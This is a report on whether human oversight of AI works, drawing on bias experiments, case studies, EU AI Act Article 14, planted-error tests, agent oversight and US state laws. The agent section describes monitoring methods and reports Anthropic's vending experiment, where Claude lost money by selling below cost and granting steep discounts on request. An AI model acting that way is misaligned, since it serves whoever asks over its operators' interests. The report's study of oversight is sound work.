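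In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

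Later studies suggest that doctors are not always this deferential. In the 2026 dermatology study, physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 65% of the cases where the AI contradicted them. The two studies differ too much to show whether doctors have become more sceptical. Experience is not a dependable safeguard, since it made no difference in the heart-sound experiment.

### Experiments with recruiters, lenders and officials

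The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, published in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

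The professionals chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much borrowed money to return. The better the chosen applicant had done, the more the professional earned. A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

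The warning made no visible difference, and the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

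Yet these professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

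EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion for overseers whose employer rewards results. It is weaker evidence about people whose job is to look for discrimination, because nobody paid the participants to be fair. The generic AI was also the more accurate of the two (about 91% against 85% in the researchers' own checks), so following it made financial sense. But many real recruiters face similar incentives, and participants in follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

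More evidence would help. Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring remain scarce.

Results for public officials are mixed too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no automation bias, meaning that participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment did not do this. They took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made them more alert.

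Selten and colleagues (2023) found that officials relied more on AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Such an overseer can catch errors that contradict their own view, but will miss any mistake they share with the system. If an official is already suspicious of the neighbourhood the software flags, for example, the review adds very little.

Whether people defer to AI or resist it may depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that most research on automation bias (deferring too much) concerns diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find. Most research on algorithm aversion (resisting too much) concerns predictions of what people will do, such as whether a student will succeed or a defendant will reoffend. People and algorithms both get some of these predictions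 wrong, and people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The newer studies broadly fit this pattern, since doctors tended to accept wrong diagnoses and recruiters tended to ignore useful predictions. A law that warns overseers only about automation bias therefore leaves out the risk that they will ignore useful predictions.

### The average over many experiments

Individual experiments can be unrepresentative, so researchers also pool them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Their earlier paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), analysed 106 older experiments, mostly with other kinds of AI. The table gives their results as Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

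| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone, the people or the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both analyses found that people do better work on average with AI, but that a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone. The analyses include few of the same studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

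In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (effect size +0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI recognised 73% of birds, people recognised 81%, and together they recognised 90%. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time.

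Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but it creates a difficulty for laws that require human oversight. Overseers are most useful where they would have done better than the AI anyway, and there is least reason to use the AI in those cases unless it saves a lot of time or money.

These averages have limitations. In nearly all the older experiments, a person made the final decision with AI advice, which is close to approving outputs one by one but unlike monitoring a system over months. Results also varied widely between studies. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Only 171 of the analysis's 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

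Short experiments may also underestimate how well people do once they have had time to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that when humans and AI are good at different kinds of cases, people need to learn when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves. Many overseers can't learn this because nobody tells them how their decisions turned out. The recruiters and lenders in the Commission's study complained about this lack of feedback.

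### Screeners who overruled faulty scores

The best-known evidence in favour of human overseers comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses official records to estimate the risk to the children and displays it as a score from 1 to 20. Workers need a supervisor's approval to close some of the highest-scoring cases without an investigation.

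The county later discovered that a technical fault had distorted some scores. For instance, database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool overlooked parts of a family's history. This gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how overseers respond to real errors on the job. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

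The workers had heard the call and could look up the families' records. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), when the tool had miscalculated a family's child welfare history, the workers could take the correct information into account because they had access to it in the county's data systems. Participants in the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, had only a recording.

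The study does not show that the workers could spot every kind of error. Most of the distorted scores were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured errors against the score the tool should have shown, not against what later happened to the child. The workers noticed that the tool had the wrong facts about a family. This method would not count a poor prediction based on the right facts as an error.

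Judges have also caught errors in recommendations, but the evidence is less reassuring. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Judges can also add bias when they overrule an algorithm. Another study found that after courts introduced a tool for deciding whom to release before trial, judges overruled its low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

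### Human review that failed

Gaudeul and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of discrimination through automated decision systems. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that many repay years of benefits. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A model scored applications by how likely they were to be incorrect, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why the model had selected a family. They could ask for documents and stop payments, but could not tell whether a score was high because of a suspicious claim or because of the applicant's nationality. Officials who know that someone is a suspect, but not why, may also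 mistake ordinary gaps in the paperwork for fraud.

Better information would not have prevented all of the harm, because the authority applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost parents a whole year's benefit. An official who realised that a family had made an honest error could still have ruined the family by following the rules. The scandal shows that human review can fail badly, but harsh rules, discrimination by people and a biased model all contributed to the harm.

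The death of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by Uber's self-driving test car in 2018, illustrates a different failure. The safety driver could see the road and could brake or steer at any time, but the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision. People usually need about a second to react. To prevent the collision, the driver would have had to notice the danger unaided, after a long period in which nothing had required attention.

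In Allegheny, workers had information the tool lacked and decided each case themselves. The Dutch officials had too little information, while the safety driver had plenty but took no active part in the task until it was too late. Three cases cannot prove a rule, but these differences explain the outcomes better than the presence of a person, which all three shared.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight policies

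For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the American scholar Ben Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. They were 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of American risk assessment, one of them the Allegheny tool.

The documents take three approaches. Some restrict only decisions made without any human involvement, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm. The most demanding require human involvement to be "meaningful", a word that also appears in Washington State's facial recognition law.

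Green argues that all three approaches have the same two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies make it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews each result, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies instead justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that oversight works, before they use it.

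The argument concerns people who oversee individual results as an algorithm produces them, such as a judge deciding whether to accept a risk score. It does not cover another important form of oversight, in which people examine thousands of past decisions for patterns.

The evidence since 2021 supports the first half of the argument fairly well. Doctors missed many errors in 2025 and 2026 even after training, most of the participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice a complete breakdown, and recruiters followed unfair advice as readily as fair advice. Unlike most of the older experiments, the ChatGPT trials and the dermatology study used generative AI, so the problem is not limited to older software.

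Human overseers do catch some AI errors, though not reliably. The dermatologists reached the right decision in a third of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the Allegheny workers recognised faulty scores in a real job. The pooled results from 2024 also suggest that people improve on an algorithm when they are better at the task than it is. That may be true of some of the government algorithms that worry Green most, which have high error rates and use crude data. An experienced caseworker with access to the file could catch many of their mistakes, although it might be better not to use such an algorithm at all.

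The second half of the argument is harder to test, and there is much less evidence for it. Green's documents show that laws treat human involvement as a reason to permit algorithms. Washington State, for example, allows agencies to use facial recognition for important decisions only if a person reviews them. But this does not show that the agencies would otherwise have given up the technology, or that legislators would have demanded better software. Wilson and colleagues repeat the argument in their paper on "humanwashing" but add no new data. They propose surveys of how often people in these jobs overrule AI, which would be a useful start.

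Green's objection applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR than to the AI Act. An agency can avoid Article 22 by adding a genuine reviewer, but under the AI Act, having an overseer does not excuse a provider from the other high-risk requirements. The objection still applies to the Act if authorities check whether a company has appointed an overseer but not whether the software works well.

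The Dutch scandal fits the theory only partly. Officials reviewed the flagged applications, but this did not protect the families. However, it is far from clear that the government accepted the model because of this review, since politicians from most parties had been demanding tougher action against benefit fraud.

An experiment could test the second half more directly. Researchers could describe the same error-prone algorithm to two groups of legislators or senior officials and tell only one group that a caseworker will review every result. They would also tell that group how few errors caseworkers catch. If many more people in that group still approved the algorithm, that would be good evidence that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable.

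## What would make human oversight effective?

Whether an overseer removes more errors than they add depends partly on how often the software is wrong. It also depends on the overseer's job, which employers and software makers can change. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

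- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives no such power, and neither does an objection that the office always ignores.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose mind wanders because the job is so dull, lacks this.
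- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions and marks down highly ranked black applicants may meet the other three conditions and still make the results worse.

These conditions fit the failures in the Netherlands and Arizona well. The Dutch benefits officials lacked epistemic access, because nobody told them why the model had selected a family. Uber's safety driver had the power to brake but had stopped paying attention.

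Sterz and colleagues add that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. People seem to share this intuition. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than those who had one. An overseer whose employer gives them no real choice may therefore also feel little responsibility.

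The conditions are more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails than for proving that it works. They require "sufficient" power and knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much is sufficient, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight.

### What the conditions demand in practice

| | What the overseer needs | How an employer or provider can undermine it |
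|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to examine each case | Setting the caseload first and dividing the day by it |
| Training | Practice on cases where the system is wrong | Only describing the system's errors in a manual |
| Interface | The data behind the output, and warnings when that data is poor | Showing only a score |
| Authority | Permission to overrule the system alone | Requiring a manager's approval for each change |
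| Incentives | No penalty for justified corrections | Rewarding the number of cases closed |

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. If a careful review takes 12 minutes, one person can review 35 cases in a seven-hour day, so an office with 700 cases a day needs 20 overseers. If it employs five, they have three minutes for each case.

Requiring overseers to justify their decisions may make them pay closer attention, but it can backfire if they have to file a report only when they overrule the system, because accepting its output is then easier. A fairer rule would ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the overseer agreed. Sterz and colleagues also discuss having overseers form their own opinion before they see the output, so that it does not influence them. This is sensible but not enough, since many doctors in the heart-sound experiment did so and the AI's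 bad advice still misled them.

Incentives matter most when one person has two conflicting duties. A recruiter who has to find the best candidates and also correct unfairness may have to interview people who look weaker on paper, and will then do one of those duties badly. The Act doesn't directly require overseers to have fitting intentions, although its fines give companies a reason to care about them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though such work cannot stop someone who means harm.

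Gaube and colleagues add that one person can rarely do all the work of oversight. They describe an example in which software rates recorded job interviews. If the sound is poor or English is not the applicant's first language, the software may transcribe the answers badly and give a lower score. Oversight then needs three roles:

- A recruiter gets a warning about a poor transcript, ignores the score and assesses the applicant independently.
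- A technician compares scores between groups over time and can stop the system.
- A compliance officer decides whether a reported pattern is unfair and what to do about it.

The recruiter cannot see a pattern across thousands of interviews, and the technician is not trained to judge an applicant. The example also shows why overseers need to see a system's inputs, which Article 14 does not mention. But when Gaube and colleagues wrote down everyone's duties in the example, they noticed that dividing the work between two designated overseers could leave neither responsible.

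They also say that people who rely on AI get less practice at the task and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, a problem that good job design can only slow down. An employer could let overseers decide some cases without the software, but would then lose some of the time the software was meant to save.

### Who answers for automation bias?

Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a person can know about a bias and still have it. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, a warning about discriminatory advice made no visible difference to what recruiters and bankers did.

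Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes. Some of the best remedies, such as giving people fewer cases, may not make anyone more aware of the bias.

A provider might include a good lesson on automation bias with its software, and an employer might then give each overseer 30 seconds per case. If the overseers approve nearly everything, including a serious error, the provider can say that it made them aware of the bias, and the employer can say that it assigned trained people and that Article 14 is addressed to the provider.

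Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and support, should be interpreted as requiring deployers to address the causes of automation bias that they control. This is convincing, because an overseer with 30 seconds per case hardly has the "necessary support". But no court has confirmed this interpretation, and an employer facing a fine would argue that the legislators could have stated this duty explicitly.

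Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers have no clear duty to carry them out. This probably goes too far, since deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. The criticism is stronger where the instructions are vague. If a manual recommends "adequate time for review", a deployer can follow it and still allow only 30 seconds.

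Even when it is clear who should be held accountable for a decision, an authority may struggle to show that the decision was biased, because people often disagree about what the right decision was. For example, whether a judge decided a case correctly can be checked only through another legal procedure, such as an appeal.

### Checklists and experiments

An authority can test oversight by inspecting the arrangements or by observing what overseers do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an experiment, real overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct errors.

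Checklists are cheap, and small companies can use them without hiring psychologists, but a company can tick every box while its overseers catch nothing. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, makes the same point in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. A regulator can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but can tell little from this about whether that person can correct the system.

Existing proposals lean towards checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. All seven of its checks for human oversight concern procedures or features, such as whether an operator can take control and whether the system keeps secure logs. None of them tests performance, whereas five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests. Engineers have long tested software under stress,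 but few companies have tested the people who oversee their AI systems.

Experiments measure what matters under the law, but they need specialists, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Companies may also have to repeat the experiments whenever the software or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive.

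The opposite order might work better. A provider could first run an experiment to measure how much time and training overseers need with its product. Auditors could then use a checklist to confirm that each customer provides that time and training. A small company would need its own experiment only if it wanted to give its overseers less time or use the product differently.

### A test with planted errors

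In its guidance on human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests that providers make such a test practical by building in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Deployers would use it before launch and for training. In one of the agency's examples, software proposes an amount of aid that does not match a family's income and needs. The official must notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount.

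The guidance does not specify how many errors to plant or how many an official must catch. In a full test, for example, a city could give ten officials 100 old applications each, with the right amounts already agreed by a panel of experts. The software would propose a wrong amount in 20 of each official's files. The officials would work with their usual screen, deadlines and workload. At 12 minutes per file, the test would take each of them about three days.

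The city should record at least four things:

- how many planted errors the officials catch, and whether they then enter the right amount
- how many correct proposals they change by mistake
- how long they spend on each file, and whether they miss more errors late in the day
- whether they miss more errors for some groups of families than for others

Suppose the officials correct 120 of the 200 planted errors (60%) and wrongly change 16 of the 800 correct proposals (2%). That cuts the number of wrong amounts in the test from 200 to 96, a 52% reduction. But the city planted far more errors than the software normally makes. If the software is normally wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 applications contain 50 errors. At the same rates, the officials would correct 30 errors and add 19, leaving 39, a reduction of only 22%.

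Even this may be too optimistic, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. If the officials caught only 35% in their daily work, they would remove 17 or 18 errors and add 19, so the city would make slightly fewer errors without the officials.

AESIA wants planted errors used only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real one. That risk is real, but airports avoid it with software that inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and notifies the screener straight afterwards. An aid office could do something similar if its software automatically withdrew each planted error before any money moved. This would show how officials perform during routine work, when they do not know that anyone is testing them.

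### What pass mark could be justified?

A simple rule such as "overseers must catch 80% of errors" would not work on its own, because an official could pass by changing almost every proposal. The pass mark should depend on the harm that remains after the review. Two requirements seem reasonable:

- **The overseer must improve on the software.** This is the break-even condition. At an error rate of 5%, officials must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong proposal as a correct one. In the example they are 30 times as likely.
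- **The officials and the software together must do at least as well as the office did before.** If officials working alone used to get 60 in 1,000 cases wrong, 39 is an improvement.

Both calculations should give more weight to errors that do more harm. Some errors, such as those that would leave a family without any income, may need a separate pass mark. To be 95% confident that officials catch at least 95% of these, the city would need to plant about 60 and find that officials caught them all.

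A small test can also pass or fail by luck. With the numbers above, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 18, just below the break-even ratio of 19, and 49. The city would need about twice as many files to be reasonably sure that its officials help, or more if a few officials made most of the mistakes.

The same method could help determine who is responsible for automation bias. Some officials could take the test in the time they normally have, and others could take as much time as they want. If only the second group catches the errors, the employer should be held responsible for the workload. If both groups miss them, the more likely cause is the provider's interface or instructions, although poor training by the employer could have the same effect.

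### Guidance and technical standards

AESIA developed its non-binding guidance in a pilot scheme with companies, to help them until European technical standards are ready. Apart from its advice on planted errors, its most important recommendation is that a person should usually validate each action of a high-risk system. It advises against letting the system act first and having a person reverse mistakes later, because the harm may be hard to undo.

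This is stricter than the Act, which also allows oversight by monitoring. It suits the agency's examples of aid payments and insulin doses, where a mistake can do serious harm. But the agency concedes that validating every action is often impossible when there are very many. An official who has to approve thousands of actions a day will probably stop reading them.

The draft European technical standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. It was still in development when AESIA revised its guidance in December 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues reported in 2026 that the technical standards for high-risk systems were due by the end of that year, but most were still missing in October.

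The technical standard on human oversight, when it arrives, may not set a threshold for effectiveness either. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the standard on accuracy describes how to measure accuracy but not how accurate a system must be. Sterz and colleagues warn that Article 14 gives so little guidance on effectiveness that a court may reject a technical standard based on it. A judge could then find the oversight ineffective even though the provider had followed the standard.

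Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. This would keep the rules up to date, but a small provider can hardly follow hundreds of psychology papers that partly contradict each other. Their alternative, a list of causes and remedies that psychologists have checked, is more practical if someone updates it regularly.

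### Forbidding what nobody can oversee

Ben Green proposes that public agencies show that oversight works before they use an algorithm. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen if oversight does not work. One answer is to forbid using the algorithm.

If the law required proof that human oversight works, a high-risk use would be forbidden until its overseers had passed a test. This would connect the Act's bans with its oversight duty. A numerical pass mark would also make the duty easier to enforce, because an inspector would only have to check the result.

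Once Article 14 of the Act applies, nobody may lawfully sell a high-risk system that people cannot effectively oversee. But the Act does not require an experiment to test whether oversight works, and most providers assess their own compliance without an outside check, so a provider can sincerely believe that its overseers are effective without ever having tested them.

The main objection is that such a rule could ban very good software. If a system is wrong in only 1% of cases, hardly anyone can improve on it by reviewing individual outputs. Banning it for that reason could leave people with worse decisions, made by officials without the software. The law could avoid this by accepting other kinds of oversight for very accurate systems, such as regular checks for patterns of error and a quick appeal to a person. A ban would then apply only if these also failed to reduce the harm to an acceptable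 level.

Several cities that use the same software for the same task could share one experiment, which would make cost less of a problem. Public authorities would be a good place to start, because people cannot choose another welfare office and a wrong decision can take away their income or freedom.

### What can Article 14 mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email or a payment account, with little human involvement. Many agents are not high-risk, so Article 14 does not cover them, but one that manages a company's recruitment would be high-risk. It might search for candidates, check their references, arrange interviews and send rejections. If it took 2,000 steps in an hour, a person would need about five and a half hours to review them at ten seconds each.

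Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 relies too heavily on people being able to follow what a system is doing and to stop or reverse it. An automatic emergency stop works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent enters new situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an agent cannot take back a rejection that the candidate has already read. The agent's provider may also know too little about the underlying model to explain its behaviour. Gaube and colleagues also accept that overseeing systems of several interacting agents in real time may be impossible in practice.

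Article 14 still leaves some room for a person to exercise control in advance, because it requires oversight measures to suit the system's level of autonomy. A person can limit which tools an agent may use, what data it may see and how much it may spend. For example, the recruitment agent could be allowed to arrange interviews but have no access to the function that sends rejections. These limits work however fast the agent acts, but they don't show whether it chooses the right people to interview, so a person still has to check some of what it does.

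One proposal is to check a random sample of an agent's steps. This works well for frequent errors. If 5% of the steps are wrong, a sample of 400 will contain about 20 mistakes. But sampling can easily miss errors that are rare and serious. If an agent makes 20 serious mistakes in 20,000 steps, a sample of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. Sampling also can't prevent irreversible mistakes, because the steps have already been taken by the time someone checks them.

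Another approach is to require approval only for consequential actions, such as rejecting a candidate or signing a contract. This puts the overseer's time where it matters most, and for irreversible actions it is probably the best option. But harm can build up from steps that look trivial. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving employees steep discounts when they asked. A manager who approved only large purchases would have missed most of this. The overseer therefore also needs to see running totals, such as the week's losses or the share of women among rejected candidates.

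Software can also help the overseer by deciding what to show them. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system goes ahead if the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set. But at 95%, up to 5% of the sets will not contain the right answer, and nobody reviews the case when such a set has only one answer.

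A second AI system can supervise an agent's every step at the agent's own speed. But it may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both use the same model, and people may trust it as uncritically as they trusted the first system. When Anthropic repeated its vending experiment with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. This one case proves little about AI supervisors in general, but it is a good reason to run the planted-error test on them too, in the workplace where they will be used.

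## Where do other countries draw the lines?

Legislators outside the EU have worried about many of the same uses of AI, but most have chosen different kinds of rules. Texas bans some uses only if someone intends the harm, Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, and Colorado will let people ask for a human review after software contributes to a decision against them.

### Texas: bans that depend on intent

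The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers several practices that also appear in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but most of the Texas bans require intent.

Texas's ban on manipulation applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" physical self-harm, harm to another person or crime. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, under the heading of circumventing informed decision-making. That provision was closer to the EU's rule, but the Legislature left it out of the final Act.

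The ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies. They may not use AI with the intent to give people a social score if the score could lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or a violation of their legal rights.

| Practice | Does the EU ban apply? | Does the Texas ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A companion app uses guilt to make lonely users spend their savings | Probably | No, because financial harm is not covered |
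| A companion app manipulates users and foreseeably drives some to self-harm, though nobody wanted this | Probably | No, because nobody intended it |
| A chatbot built for the purpose openly urges people to shoplift | Probably not, unless it manipulates or deceives them | Yes |
| A city scores benefit claimants using their social media posts | Yes, to the city and its supplier | Probably, but only to the city |
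| A life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data | It can | No, because the insurer is private |

Texas is stricter only in the case of the shoplifting chatbot. Its ban does not require a hidden technique, a distorted decision or significant harm, so the attorney general could act against a chatbot that had not yet persuaded anyone.

Intent matters much less for social scoring than for manipulation, because a city that buys scoring software plainly intends to score people, even if it does not intend to harm them. The city could still argue that a fraud score is not a "social score", a term the Act does not define.

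The main argument for an intent test is that companies know what they are trying to do, so they can tell in advance whether they are breaking the law. This helps a small firm whose chatbot runs on another company's model and may behave in ways the firm cannot predict. But intent is hard to prove, because few companies write down that they want their users to hurt themselves. If a company kept a feature after its own staff had linked it to suicides, a court might infer intent, but the company would reply that knowing about a harm is different from intending it.

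The test also gives companies little reason to look for harm they did not intend. The Act partly makes up for this by protecting a company that discovers a violation through its own testing. But a company that never tests is also safe, as long as it had no bad intent.

Texas's rule on sexual images is narrower still. It forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A general image generator always has other purposes, so the rule would not have covered Grok. Even the operator of a nudifier app could claim that it also meant to serve people who had consented. Neither defence would be enough on its own under the EU's ban.

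Texas also bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Act, a worse effect on one group is not enough by itself to prove this intent.

Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, and only after giving the company 60 days to correct the violation. A company pays no penalty if it corrects the violation in that time, documents the correction and changes its policies. Otherwise, it faces a penalty of up to $12,000 for a violation it could have corrected, up to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

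Federal law could still override the Texas law. In a statement filed with the signed copy of *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the governor told state agencies to protect the state's federal funding if Congress stopped states from enforcing AI rules.

### What became of Colorado's AI law?

Colorado's initial law focused on the effects of AI systems. It required companies that developed or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone who received an adverse decision could appeal, with human review "if technically feasible".

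That law never took effect. Colorado had already postponed its start from February to June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. The US Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. On 27 April 2026, a judge suspended enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's planned request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had joined in asking the court to put the case on hold.

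Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The 2024 law had passed by 41 to 22 and 28 to 7.

*Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the new law drops the duty of care and yearly impact assessments. It retains duties to inform people and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. However, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted in May that xAI's pending challenge could still delay the law.

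Colorado replaced its law about discriminatory effects before any judge had ruled on the constitutional argument against it, so its retreat is weak evidence that such a law must fail in court. It does show how hard it is to sustain such a law politically when the federal government opposes it. Texas had avoided the constitutional objection by requiring intent.

### Human review after the decision

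Colorado's new law keeps the right to a human review and describes it in more detail than the old law's summary did. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company must tell people within 30 days if AI materially influenced a decision that went against them, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. They can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

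The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output. They must also consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". This last condition is stricter than the EU's rule on automation bias, which concerns only awareness of the bias, but a breach will be just as hard to prove.

In August 2026, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules for such reviews. Where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer also could not use automated decision-making software for the review. A company claiming that a review was not commercially reasonable would have to prove it, and the rules would presume that a review was commercially reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone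 a basic need.

The draft would require a more thorough review when the stakes are higher, as two of its examples show. In the first, a landlord refuses to renew a lease because software counted rule violations for which an investigation had already cleared the tenant. The reviewer would have to consider the tenant's evidence, unless the landlord could show that doing so was impossible or could not change the result. In the second, a shop's software refuses someone a store card. The reviewer would only have to check that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low. This limited check is a sensible use of the reviewer's time when only a store card is at stake.

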